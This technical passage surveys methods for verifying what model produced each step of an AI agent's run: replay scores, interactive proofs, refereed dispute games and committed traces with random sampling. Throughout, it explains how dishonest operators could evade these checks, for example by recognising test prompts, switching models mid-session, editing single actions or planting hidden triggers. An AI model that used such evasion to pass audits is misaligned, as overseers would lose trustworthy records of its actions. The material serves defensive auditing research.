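$$\delta=\big(\ell[\hat t]+T\,g[\hat t]\big)-\big(\ell[t^*]+T\,g[t^*]\big)$$

6. It averages the scores over many tokens and rejects the batch if the average exceeds a threshold set from honest runs.

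A matching token scores zero and a near-tie scores slightly more. A token that the verifier's filter excludes would score infinity, so the verifier caps the score.

Without the seed, the verifier could only check whether the tokens were plausible, which a provider can fake. Karvonen and colleagues quantised a model to 4 bits and lowered its temperature until its tokens were, on average, as likely as those of the original. A likelihood test then did little better than chance, but Token-DiFR still detected the substitution.

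The tests covered three open models on 2,000 prompts, with roughly a million tokens for each configuration. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three, with honest runs from two types of GPU. A value of 1 means the scores separate honest from faulty batches perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance. The values cover only thresholds that falsely flag at most 1 per cent of honest batches.

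| What the provider changed | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights quantised to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored intermediate values cut to 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The bottom row shows that the tolerance can let a change go undetected. Differences between the two GPU types completely hid the change of temperature, even after 10,000 tokens. The verifier could detect it after a few thousand tokens when it used the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider.

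At temperature zero there is no sampling noise to recreate, so an outsider can test a provider of an open model without the provider's cooperation. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B. Two of them, Groq and Silicon Flow, behaved much as advertised. The other three diverged more, but two of these used an older template for wrapping the user's message, which probably explains much of the difference. A high divergence score shows that something differed from the specification, but not that anyone cheated. An agent's recorded context has to include this template.

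A provider that knows about such tests could serve the correct model only for requests at temperature zero. Requests at other temperatures can be checked only if the provider reveals how it samples and lets the customer set the seed. Under those conditions, any logged request to an open model can be checked after the fact, as the ICML 2026 version of *DiFR* describes. For agent runs, this requires the harness to log a seed for every model call.

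### From a batch to one false step

Karvonen and colleagues recommend batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and say that these verify the batch as a whole, not each answer in it. This suits a customer who suspects a provider of quantising everything, but is poorly suited to finding one false step in a 200-step run.

Suppose a run has 200 steps of 200 tokens each, or 40,000 tokens in total, and the operator used a 4-bit model for one step. In the tests with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score was 0.05 for the 4-bit model, 0.00 for honest runs on one type of GPU and 0.02 for honest runs on another. The 4-bit step raises the run's average by 0.05/200, or 0.00025, which is about one eightieth of the difference between honest runs on the two types of GPU.

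If the verifier scores each of the 200 steps separately, any step can raise a false alarm. At a 1 per cent chance per step, an honest run has an 87 per cent chance of at least one false alarm ($1-0.99^{200}$). To keep the chance for the whole run at 1 per cent, the verifier has to allow only about 0.005 per cent per step, and this stricter threshold misses more false steps.

A hand-edited action can be even harder to find. If the operator changes the recipient of an email, the first token of the new address will probably be flagged as suspicious when checked against the verifier's model. The remaining tokens may not be, since the model predicts them from the beginning of the address, and the full address may appear elsewhere in the context. That can leave one suspicious token in a run of 40,000, but honest runs contain suspicious tokens too. In the tests with Qwen3-8B, the verifier's filter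 excluded about 5 in every 10,000 honest tokens, or about 20 in a run of this size.

A more promising approach is to check separately the tokens that matter most, such as recipients, amounts and account numbers. At the same rate, a 20-token field would raise a false alarm in about 1 per cent of honest cases, which a person could review. Karvonen and colleagues drew their test batches from randomly selected tokens, so their results don't show how well this would work.

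With a tolerance, checking a false step no longer always exposes it, so even a verifier that checks all 200 steps has a soundness error above zero.

### Comparing whole answers

Without access to logits, a verifier can only run the model again and compare the two texts. Zhou tested this on nine models from seven providers, running 100 prompts ten times each at temperature zero, and compared 15,120 pairs of answers. (The paper gives 5,400 model calls, but nine models, 100 prompts and ten repetitions would make 9,000.) The main measure, CharMatch, is the share of positions at which two texts have the same character.

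Two answers from the same model had an average CharMatch score of 0.538, compared with 0.114 for answers from different models. Averages for individual models included 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5, the highest, 0.617 for GPT-4.1, and 0.169 for Kimi K2.5, the lowest. CharMatch is harsh because one extra word near the beginning shifts every later character. Zhou cites Karvonen and colleagues' 98 per cent agreement as evidence that regenerated answers are nearly identical, but that figure comes from a verifier given the recorded tokens at every position. Zhou's own results show that answers can be much less similar when the model has to write the whole answer again.

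They also make it hard to choose a threshold. For CharMatch, the best single threshold is 0.146. At that value, the share of honest answers that fail and the share of wrong-model answers that pass add up to about 43 per cent. For prose, Zhou suggests a lower threshold of 0.10, but the average for different models is 0.114, so a typical answer from the wrong model would pass. Zhou incorrectly says that this average is well below the threshold.

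Two texts can also score highly despite a serious difference. If an operator replaces a 20-character address in a 1,000-character email with another of the same length, the two versions still match in at least 98 per cent of positions, which meets even the 0.98 threshold Zhou sets for code.

### What fifty passed checks establish

Zhou's Bounded Divergence theorem gives the conclusion that a verifier may draw when a possibly substituted model passes $n$ checks in a row. Let $p$ be the share of prompts on which the substitute would fail. If the prompts are independent, it passes all $n$ checks with probability $(1-p)^n$. The verifier rules out every value of $p$ for which this probability is below a chosen level $\alpha$, which leaves

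$$p\;\le\;1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

At 99 per cent confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the limit is about 8.8 per cent for 50 checks (Zhou's table has 8.9), 2.3 per cent for 200 and 0.9 per cent for 500. The mathematics is standard and correct, but its assumptions are hard to meet.

The prompts have to be drawn independently from the work the agent will actually do. Fifty steps from one run don't qualify, because they share most of their context and concern a single task. Fifty questions from a public benchmark don't qualify either if the agent will be processing invoices.

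The substitute also has to behave the same way whether or not someone is checking. An operator who recognises the test prompts can send those to the declared model and all other requests to a different one. The operator would then pass every check, but the verifier could not apply the limit of 8.8 per cent to real customers' requests. The verifier can prevent this by choosing which requests to check from a trace the operator has already committed to.

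Zhou gives some evidence that secret changes to a model are hard to confine. In one experiment, three kinds of hidden trigger were trained into three open models, and the altered models were compared with the originals on ordinary prompts. Replay detected at least 90 per cent of the altered models in all 357 configurations, because the training had also changed their normal answers. Zhou leaves open whether more careful training could avoid this. The experiment also doesn't cover an operator who uses the declared model for most requests and overrides it by hand for a few.

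Even when both premises hold, the theorem limits how often the substitute deviates, not how much harm it does. Suppose an agent misbehaves only when an invoice names one supplier, about once in 10,000 prompts. It passes 50 random checks 99.5 per cent of the time and 500 checks 95 per cent of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.5 per cent, or one step in a 200-step run, takes 919 checks without a failure. Zhou concedes in a later discussion that an adversary can always deviate on the outputs that nobody checks. The theorem therefore helps detect routine substitution but offers little protection against a single harmful action, such as a payment to the wrong account.

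### Three agents in a chain

Replay gets harder when agents pass work to one another. Suppose one agent collects quotes for a manager, a second ranks them, and a third orders from the top-ranked supplier. Replay works for the first and third agents, but the second runs on a model whose answers nobody can reproduce.

The second agent's operator moves its favourite supplier to the top of the ranking and signs it with a valid signature. When the verifier replays the third agent on this ranking, the declared model again orders from the first supplier on the list, so the check succeeds. The same happens in a single run when the verifier checks the step after a hand-edited action.

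Zhou's Chain Verifiability theorem generalises this. If the agent at position $k$ (2 in the example) can't be checked, no later output can be traced back through verified computation to the person who started the chain, however well the later agents repeat themselves. Zhou recommends using the most repeatable models in the middle of a chain and the least repeatable at the end. Where that isn't possible, a person could review the output, protected hardware could attest to it, or two systems could each do the work.

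The theorem limits only what replay can establish, so a verifier who obtains the quotes independently can still see that the ranking was wrong. The theorem also classifies too many agents as verifiable, because the chain breaks only at agents that offer no replay. An agent checked with the CharMatch threshold of 0.10 counts as verifiable, although a typical answer from the wrong model would pass that check.

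Replaying the third agent also requires its true input. Zhou has the sender sign a hash of each message, much as suppliers could sign their quotes. This fails if the sender and receiver collude, and it gives an outsider little assurance when one operator runs the whole chain.

### Models whose weights the verifier lacks

Token-DiFR and the fingerprint methods all require the model's weights. If the model is closed, only its provider and those the provider gives access to can run them. Providers themselves have good reason to run them. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks, prevented the model from choosing the most likely tokens, and put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. But when a provider tests itself, outsiders have to trust its report of the result.

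An outsider who sends the recorded context back to the provider usually gets text without the full logits, so they have to compare whole answers, with the uncertainty seen in Zhou's results. The provider may also have changed the model without changing its name. Zhou's certificates can't rule this out, because for closed models they cover only public details such as the name and version. Zhou suggests that customers negotiate a right to replay.

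Statistical tests of many answers can need less access. Karvonen and colleagues describe one by Gao and colleagues that compares a sample of a service's answers with a sample from a source the verifier trusts. Another, by Zhu and colleagues, does need the model's weights, because it typically compares each answer from the service with 100 from a local copy. Such tests can reveal that a service no longer behaves like the reference, but not whether it produced a particular logged action. Even with a notarised session, the verifier has to trust the provider on that point.

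## Interactive challenge and response

A verifier who can't rerun the model can still question the prover, but the answers add evidence to the record only if the prover can't predict the questions. A prover that knows the verifier always asks about steps 1, 100 and 200 will report those three steps honestly, and its answers then show no more than a prepared statement would. If the questions are unpredictable, the prover has to commit to its whole account before it knows which steps it will be asked about.

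### Written proofs and random questions

Complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems need, describes precisely what a verifier gains by asking questions. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard definitions. In a written proof, the prover hands over a certificate for a statement, and a fast program accepts or rejects the certificate. The statement is true exactly when some certificate of reasonable length makes the program accept. Problems with such certificates form the class NP. Anyone can run the program at any time, so a certificate is self-contained and transferable.

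In an *interactive proof*, the prover and verifier exchange messages over several rounds, and the verifier may use random numbers that the prover can't see. Some prover must be able to get a true statement accepted with high probability. For a false statement, the definition requires that

$$\Pr[\text{the verifier accepts}]\le\varepsilon_s\quad\text{for every prover}$$

where $\varepsilon_s$ is the soundness error. The bound holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

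The usual example concerns graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Two graphs have the same structure if relabelling the points of one produces the other. A prover can show that they do by writing down the relabelling, but nobody knows a short certificate that works for every pair with different structures. Two messages are enough to test the claim that they differ:

1. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles its labels and sends the result.
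2. The prover names the graph it came from.

If the structures differ, a powerful prover always answers correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled graph gives no clue about the verifier's choice, and the prover is right half the time. After 23 rounds, a false claim passes with probability $2^{-23}$, or about one in eight million. Shu and colleagues set this limit for the protocols in their benchmark of AI provers. The verifier must keep its choice secret, because a prover who knew it would answer correctly even if the graphs had the same structure.

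The cryptographer Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs cover every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes. This class includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger. A weak verifier can therefore check claims about computations it could never run. But the theorem applies only to exact mathematical statements, so it doesn't cover claims like "the supplier quoted 900 dollars on Tuesday".

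It also assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) drops this assumption and studies people who question a language model. In its example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks a randomly chosen requirement against fixed records. If there are $J$ requirements, a schedule with a conflict fails each check with probability at least $1/J$. With 100 requirements and one conflict, 50 checks find the conflict about 40 per cent of the time.

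Each extra check also makes a true claim more likely to be rejected, because the model may answer badly or the organiser may misread a record. If either happens in 1 per cent of rounds, a perfect schedule fails a 50-round check about 40 per cent of the time. Asking more questions helps only if errors in honest rounds are much rarer than 1 per cent. A verifier who replays an agent's steps with a tolerance faces the same problem.

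### Asking the agent that is running now

The term "challenge-response" covers several different checks. The most familiar is a login check, which *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts for agents that meet for the first time. The verifying agent sends a *nonce*, a random number used only once, and the other agent signs the nonce together with its own credentials. Replaying an old reply fails because it contains the wrong nonce.

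The verifier then sends a small task with a deadline, such as summarising a new text, looking up the date and computing the text's hash. Another model call checks whether the answer fits the tools' outputs. Finally, each agent hashes its copy of their conversation, and the verifier compares its hash with the signed one it receives from the other agent. The exchange took about 13.5 seconds, even with 50 pairs of agents running at once. The identity check took nearly half of that time, mostly waiting for blockchain queries.

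These checks test an agent's present condition but not its past behaviour. The signed nonce shows that someone with the right key is responding now. The task shows that the responder has access to a competent model and the tools, but an operator could pass it by forwarding the task to a different agent.

Xu and colleagues argue that an adversary can't misreport the agent's context without forging a signature or finding two inputs with the same hash. But their adversary may control the agent, and therefore its key. Such an adversary can keep a clean copy of the conversation for hashing and run the model on a different one. The hash can still detect when an honest agent has lost part of its memory through a fault.

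A nonce can help a later audit if the verifier sends it during the run. If the operator has to include the nonce in the context of step 57, for example, the operator can't have prepared that context before the nonce arrived.

### Asking the model after the run

Customers can send test prompts to a model service to check whether it is running the model they paid for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats this as a statistical test of the service's answers. But a test prompt starts a new computation, so a service that used a cheaper model at step 120 can use the declared one for the test.

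A service may also replace the genuine model only occasionally. *API-TAIL* (2026) assumes that it does so independently for each request with some probability, and identifies small probabilities as the hard and economically relevant case. If the probability is 0.5 per cent, there is a 78 per cent chance that 50 test prompts all reach the genuine model.

A service may recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) found that a simple classifier recognised 98 per cent of test prompts of several common kinds while misclassifying 1 per cent of real requests. Questions about obscure facts are harder to spot. *KBF* (2026) uses questions about facts near the limit of a model's knowledge. Tian's classifier recognised none of these until it was given an example,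 and 40 per cent after it was given one. A *KBF* audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about 0.67 dollars.

Tian mainly studies a reseller that switches models during a conversation, which matters for agents because their runs are long. The reseller sends the first four turns to the model the customer pays for and the next four to a cheaper one. Later turns cost the most because each request includes the whole history, so the switch cuts the reseller's bill by 52 to 61 per cent. The cheaper model also imitates the style of the earlier turns. When DeepSeek replaced Claude Sonnet, a text classifier's detection rate was 97 per cent in DeepSeek's own conversations but 72 per cent after a switch.

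Asking for random numbers still exposed every substitute, because models differ in which numbers they tend to pick. But a long conversation history changes these tendencies in genuine models too. With thresholds set on fresh conversations, the test wrongly flagged the genuine Sonnet in 28 per cent of long sessions and the genuine Gemma in all of them.

Tian's method, LINEUP, sends the same history to the official model several times and ranks the reseller's reply among the official ones. It flagged 5.6 per cent of honest sessions and detected 81 per cent of substituted ones after four turns. It needed 16 extra calls, which cost about 45 cents for Sonnet.

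LINEUP tests replies that the customer received, so it comes closer to checking a past step than other test prompts do. However, it is weak on any single step. With $m$ official replies and a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, its chance of detecting a substitute in one turn is at most $(m+1)\alpha$. For four replies and a rate of 5 per cent, that limit is 25 per cent, so one false step in a 200-step run would usually go undetected.

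### Asking about a record that is already fixed

To find out what happened at step 120, the verifier has to ask about it after the operator has committed to its trace. The verifier can then open entries at random or get help from a second party that has repeated the computation and knows where its result differs.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013), in *Refereed delegation of computation*, developed a protocol in which a client gives the same program to two or more servers and accepts the answer if they agree. If they disagree, a *referee*, who may be the client, finds the first point where their computations diverged and recomputes only the step that follows it. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs and tested it on cloud servers.

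For the 200-step run, suppose that an auditor has rerun the declared model on the operator's recorded contexts and got a different action at step 120. They could settle the dispute as follows:

1. Each side commits to its version of the trace, with a hash chain running through the entries.
2. The referee asks both sides for entry 100. The entries match, so the first difference comes later. Entry 150 differs, so it lies between 101 and 150. At most eight such halvings find the first disputed step.
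3. Within that step, the two sides compare tokens, and then the operations that the model performed to compute the first disputed token.
4. The referee takes the agreed inputs of the first disputed operation, such as one matrix multiplication, recomputes it and rejects the side whose output is wrong.

The hash chain is essential for agents. If the operator edited step 120, steps 121 to 200 would still replay correctly, so without the chain both sides' final entries would be identical and the referee would see no dispute. With the chain, the two sides' entries differ from step 120 onwards.

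Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, use the same device inside a neural network. They pair each intermediate value with a hash of all the values before it:

$$A_k=\big[a_k,\;H(a_0,\dots,a_{k-1})\big]$$

According to a proof sketch, the referee always accepts the correct claim if at least one side is honest. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of values, so a billion values take 30 rounds.

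*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to training and running machine-learning models. The first stage finds the disputed training step, using batches of hashes instead of halving because hashes are short. The second stage finds the disputed operation. All 200 hashes for an agent run would take 6,400 bytes, so a single message from each side could replace the eight rounds of halving.

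In the second stage, each side lists the operations of the disputed step with hashes of their inputs and outputs. If the lists disagree about which operation comes next, the referee consults the model's specification. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it to the agreed starting state or to the earlier operation that produced it. The referee has to compute something only if they disagree about an output, and that computation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

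Other systems stop narrowing the dispute at different points. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) narrows it to a layer of the model and then to one matrix multiplication. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the OPML system runs the model on a simulated processor, so the final check covers only low-level commands. This suits a referee that is a program on a blockchain, where computation is expensive.

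A referee can't recompute a tool's response. If the operator's trace contains a quote of 900 dollars and the auditor believes the supplier quoted 1,200, settling the dispute requires the supplier's signature or a notarised session. Invented quotes like those in the purchasing fraud would not cause a dispute, since both sides would replay the same ones.

### The cost of getting identical results

Two honest provers with different hardware can get slightly different results, and a referee who expects exact agreement would then reject one of them. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library of routines that perform additions in the same order on every supported GPU. The table shows how much longer RepOps took than standard routines.

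| Model | GPU | Running the model | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

The results for whole models are a better guide to overhead than those for matrix multiplication alone, which are inconsistent. The paper's introduction gives an overhead of less than 30 per cent for large matrices, but in its tests the overhead was 60 to 70 per cent on one type of GPU.

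Running the 8-billion-parameter model under Verde takes almost four times the usual computation, since a second provider repeats the work. Arun and colleagues estimate that cryptographic proofs take at least 10,000 times the usual computation. But the version of RepOps they tested handled only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU. Large models usually run at lower precision on several GPUs, so Verde's measurements don't show how much computation it would take to referee a current frontier agent.

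*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) allows small differences in results. It measures how much each operation's result varies between types of GPU and sets a threshold accordingly. In a dispute, the challenger points to the first part of the computation that exceeds its threshold, and the two sides narrow down the disagreement from there. Providers can keep their ordinary GPU routines, and the method added only 0.3 per cent to the response time of Qwen3-8B.

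The final decision is harder than in Verde, because a result can be slightly wrong and still acceptable. A referee can apply worst-case limits on rounding error, but these are loose enough that up to 2.4 per cent of deliberate attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded. No attack got past the measured thresholds, but a small committee has to vote to apply them, so the verifier must also trust a majority of that committee.

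### One honest prover

Verde guarantees that the referee accepts an honest prover's result, even when many other provers are dishonest. If every prover lies and all their results differ, the referee exposes all but one of them and accepts the last false result. If they all submit the same false result, there is no dispute to expose it.

Requiring one honest prover is less demanding than requiring an honest majority, but it may still be hard to achieve. An operator could secretly run the second prover too. Arun and colleagues also warn that providers may suffer related faults, for instance because they rent space in the same data centre. A customer or insurer who would lose money from a false result is a better candidate for second prover, but needs access to the model's weights. If the model is closed, the only second prover available may be another department of the company that supplied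 the first.

Many systems avoid running every computation twice by accepting a result unless someone challenges it within a set period. The guarantee depends on at least one honest party checking the result in time. *EigenAI* (2026) uses such a period for language-model outputs and describes verification as most valuable when an agent's output triggers an irreversible action or settles a dispute. But if an agent makes a payment immediately, a successful challenge comes after the money has gone. The operator has to delay the payment until the period ends or provide a deposit large enough to cover the loss.

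### Comparing two models with one expensive question

A buyer may want to know which of two agents wrongly approves fewer invoices, rather than whether one recorded computation was correct. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) studies how to choose the better of two models when finding a correct answer is expensive. In the paper's example, finding one requires a laboratory experiment; for invoices, it might require a full audit. The verifier again has two provers, one of whom is honest.

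In the simplest version, the verifier draws a random sample of cases. Both provers report what each model answers and, where needed, the correct answer. If the reports differ, the verifier checks one disputed value itself and trusts the rest of the report from the prover who got it right. This is safe because the honest prover makes no false reports.

Random samples don't work well when both models are almost perfect and differ on only one case in a billion. Canetti and colleagues solve this with another halving procedure. One prover states a total for all possible cases and a total for each half. If the overall total is false, at least one of the half totals must be false too, and the other prover points to it. They repeat this until only one case remains, which the verifier checks. The verifier can use totals checked this way to draw a fair sample of the rare cases on which the models disagree.

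Let $L(h)$ be the error rate of model $h$. Except with a small probability that the verifier can set, it chooses a model that satisfies

$$L(h_{\text{chosen}})\le(1+\varepsilon)\,\min\{L(h_0),L(h_1)\}$$

after looking up the correct answer just once. If some errors count more than others, the factor rises to $3+\varepsilon$. With a single prover, comparable accuracy would require looking up almost every correct answer.

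The provers may need time that grows exponentially with the length of the inputs, and Canetti and colleagues show that no general method can avoid this under standard assumptions. The protocol also treats a model as a function that the parties can query at will, but someone has to reset an agent's tools and environment before each case. The result is impressive as theory but not yet a practical way to compare agents, and it could not establish what either agent did in a particular run.

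### Provers who stop answering

Unlike replay, an interactive check needs a prover who stays reachable and keeps its trace until the last possible dispute is over. The text takes little space to store. Two hundred contexts of 20,000 tokens each take about 16 megabytes, based on Xu and colleagues' estimate of about 40 megabytes for 10 million tokens.

The model's intermediate values take far more space. A prover can recompute them when someone asks, but only if it still has suitable hardware and software. Arun and colleagues estimate that saving 20 checkpoints while training an 8-billion-parameter model takes a few hundred gigabytes, and that settling a dispute then requires rerunning less than 6 per cent of the training. They estimate that 100 checkpoints would take a few terabytes and reduce the rerun to about 1 per cent.

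A prover's failure to answer a challenge, like a missing trace, doesn't prove that its claim was false. The prover may have gone bankrupt, lost its connection or promised a customer that it would keep the data secret. All the parties can do is agree in advance on the consequences of not answering.

In TAO, the provider puts down a deposit. During a dispute, each side has a deadline in every round, and whoever misses it loses the round. A coordinator records the messages and their times, since a dishonest verifier could otherwise claim to have asked a question it never sent. Yao and colleagues used an Ethereum test network as the coordinator, but note that a trusted central service would also work.

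The deposit has to be large if challenges are rare. Suppose that an operator gains $g$ from a false step and that someone exposes it with probability $q$, in which case the operator loses both the gain and a deposit $D$. Cheating doesn't pay if

$$qD>(1-q)\,g$$

If $q$ is 5 per cent, the deposit must be more than 19 times the gain, so protecting a payment of 10,000 dollars requires a deposit of more than 190,000 dollars. The penalty for not answering must be at least as large as the penalty for proven fraud, or a guilty operator would stop answering once the questions got close to the false step.

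Challengers can also abuse the rules, for instance by disputing every result to keep a competitor busy, so *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* requires a deposit from them too. Grigor and colleagues consider these economic assumptions and complicated dispute procedures a disadvantage of the whole approach. Even if the penalties work as a deterrent, taking a silent operator's deposit doesn't reveal what happened at step 120.

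### Convincing someone who was not there

Suppose a verifier questions an operator in private and then tells a court that all 20 answers were correct. The court cannot know whether the exchange took place. In the graph example, the transcript is a list of shuffled graphs, each with the name of the graph it came from. The verifier shuffled the graphs and knows all the names, so it could have written the whole transcript without a prover.

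Some protocols are designed so that a transcript can't convince anyone who didn't take part. A proof is *zero-knowledge* if the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. Cryptographers establish this by showing that the verifier could have produced an equally convincing transcript alone, which is also why the transcript isn't evidence for anyone else.

Signatures solve part of the problem. If the operator signs each answer together with the question and a hash of all earlier messages, the verifier can't invent answers. If the verifier signs its questions in the same way, the operator can't later replace a difficult question with an easy one. The hashes also show that the operator fixed its root before the verifier signed its questions.

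However, signatures don't show that the questions were unpredictable. A colluding operator and verifier can agree in advance to check 20 harmless steps and still produce a validly signed transcript. A court can therefore rely on a signed transcript if it trusts the verifier, for example because a regulator appointed them. Otherwise, the questions have to come from a source that neither side controls, such as a public randomness beacon.

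A signed transcript is much stronger evidence when the operator fails a check than when it passes. If the operator signed the output of a disputed operation, and recomputing it on the agreed inputs gives a different result, anyone with those inputs can confirm the contradiction. This holds whether the verifier chose its questions at random, acted on a tip or colluded with a competitor, whereas the strength of a passed check as evidence depends on how the verifier chose them. An operator that expects to fail can refuse to sign the last answer, which leaves the court with the coordinator's record of a missed deadline.

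## Committing to a trace and checking a random sample

Suppose an operator claims that the declared model produced all 200 steps of a run. The operator can commit to the trace by sending the verifier a 32-byte root, and later reveal only the entries the verifier asks for. The verifier doesn't have to replay the whole run, but it has to judge the unrevealed entries by the ones it sees.

### The order of events

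The procedure has five stages:

1. The agent runs, and the harness records each step.
2. The operator builds a Merkle tree over the 200 entries and sends the verifier the root and the number of entries.
3. The verifier draws ten step numbers at random and sends them to the operator.
4. The operator opens those ten entries, each with its path to the root.
5. The verifier checks the paths and then the contents, for example by running the declared model on each recorded context.

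If stages 2 and 3 were swapped, the operator could report the ten chosen steps truthfully and write anything in the other 190 entries.

Lim and Yong (2026) add in *Seal, Then Sample* that only one commitment per run may count. Otherwise, an operator could register twenty versions of a trace, wait for the challenge, and choose a version whose false steps the sample had missed. An operator that could compute the challenge itself would have the same advantage, because it could try commitments in private until the sample missed the false steps. A refusal to open an entry must also count as a failed check.

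### The odds of drawing a false step

Suppose a trace has $N$ entries, $k$ of them are false, and the verifier draws $s$ different entries at random. There are $\binom{N}{s}$ possible samples, all equally likely, and $\binom{N-k}{s}$ of them contain no false entry. The verifier therefore draws at least one false entry with probability

$$P=1-\frac{\binom{N-k}{s}}{\binom{N}{s}}$$

For a single false entry, this is simply $s/N$. The table gives the results for a run of 200 steps.

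| Steps checked | 1 false step | 5 false steps | 10 false steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0% | 22.8% | 40.9% |
| 20 | 10.0% | 41.3% | 66.0% |
| 51 | 25.5% | 77.4% | 95.1% |
| 90 | 45.0% | 95.2% | 99.8% |
| 190 | 95.0% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In a trace of 200 steps, the verifier has to check 51 random steps to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one if ten are false, but 190 if only one is.

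A single false step is also easy to produce in an agent run. Lim and Yong point out that changing one intermediate value inside a neural network usually makes two parts of the computation wrong, the part that should have produced the value and the part that uses it. To leave only one part wrong, the cheat has to recompute everything that follows. In an agent run, this takes no extra effort because the model computes the later steps after the operator rewrites an action.

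Checking each sampled step more strictly barely improves these odds. If a check exposes a false step with probability $d$, the chance of catching a single false step is $ds/N$. With ten samples, raising $d$ from 0.9 to 1 raises that chance from 4.5 to 5 per cent. Lim and Yong show that the verifier accepts a false record with probability at most $q+\varepsilon$, where $q$ is the chance that the sample misses every false part and $\varepsilon$ is the chance that a false part passes its check. Here $q$ is 0.95. A cryptographic proof can make $\varepsilon$ practically zero, but it can't reduce $q$. An error-correcting code can spread one error over many places, where a small sample would find it, but a plain trace has no such encoding.

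### Proving part of a model call

Lim and Yong's protocol, Sampled Layerwise Proofs, samples within a single model call. It divides the model's layers into consecutive chunks, 47 for the small model TinyLlama and 163 for Llama-2-70B. The provider commits to the intermediate values at every boundary between chunks before learning which chunks it has to prove. It then proves cryptographically that each selected chunk's output follows from its input and the registered weights. Neighbouring chunks share one committed boundary, so the provider can't claim one value as the output of the first chunk and another as the input of the second.

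The provider must also prove two chunks, called *anchors*, every time. One connects the customer's prompt to the first boundary, and the other connects the last boundary to the answer. Without them, a valid proof might belong to a different prompt or answer. When Lim and Yong changed one token of an answer after completing the proof, the verifier rejected it. But the anchors don't protect the middle of the computation, since a provider can run the last chunk correctly on a false boundary value.

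Lim and Yong proved the same TinyLlama trace at five settings. The second column of the table comes from the formula above, with 45 chunks to sample from.

| Random chunks | Chance of drawing one false chunk | Time to commit and prove | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (anchors only) | 0% | 62.5 s | 76 KiB | 0.9 s |
| 2 | 4.4% | 159.1 s | 1.25 MiB | 1.5 s |
| 5 | 11.1% | 276.8 s | 1.77 MiB | 1.7 s |
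| 10 | 22.2% | 324.7 s | 5.08 MiB | 3.7 s |
| 45 (all) | 100% | 1,256.1 s | 25.98 MiB | 17.7 s |

With five random chunks, the provider proves seven of the 47 chunks, taking 22.0 per cent as long as for the full proof and producing a proof 6.8 per cent as large. But if only one chunk is false, the verifier has an 11.1 per cent chance of drawing it, so each percentage point of detection takes about twice as much proving time as in the full proof. One reason is that committing to every boundary and proving the anchors takes a minute even with no random chunks. Each row is a single measurement and chunks differ in size, so the exact ratios would vary from draw to draw.

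For Llama-2-70B, Lim and Yong proved three random chunks and the two anchors. Committing and proving took 21 minutes, and verification took 46 seconds and did not require a copy of the weights. If one chunk was false, the chance that the sample included it was 3/161, or 1.9 per cent. At that rate, a 95 per cent chance of detection would require 160 independent audits, with the provider repeating the same falsification each time. Lim and Yong calculate that even if every request is audited, the penalty must be more than about 54 times the gain to make cheating unprofitable.

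The 70B test shows that such a proof is possible at this size but isn't yet practical, because computing the answer alone took 13.5 hours. The proof system requires whole-number arithmetic, so it uses an integer version of the model. For TinyLlama, the integer version chose the same next token as the original in about 85 per cent of positions. If an operator ran its agent on ordinary GPU software and later repeated a step with the integer version, the proof would cover only the repetition. Lim and Yong work for TrueOpen, which intends to deploy the protocol.

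They also packed twelve short requests into one proof, because proving takes about as long for a few tokens as for many. The combined proof took 182 seconds, compared with an estimated 1,188 seconds for twelve separate proofs. But all twelve requests share one random draw. If an operator packed its agent's steps this way and the draw missed chunk 30, chunk 30 would go unchecked for every step in the proof.

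### Cheaper checks of the opened values

Other designs also commit to a model's intermediate values but check the opened ones without such computationally heavy proofs. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) uses a *sparse autoencoder*, an extra network that translates the values in one layer into a long list of features, few of which are active at once. At each position in the text, the provider records the 32 most active features. It commits to these records in a Merkle tree and sends the root with its answer. The verifier opens random positions, compares them with reference values from honest runs on 96 test prompts, and rejects the session if the average deviation exceeds a threshold.

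Liu tested 17 substitutes for three declared models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The substitutes included smaller models from the same family, models from other developers, and models that Liu trained to resemble the declared one. The verifier rejected all 17. It accepted all 112 honest samples from the smallest declared model, so the false-alarm rate for that model is probably below 2.6 per cent.

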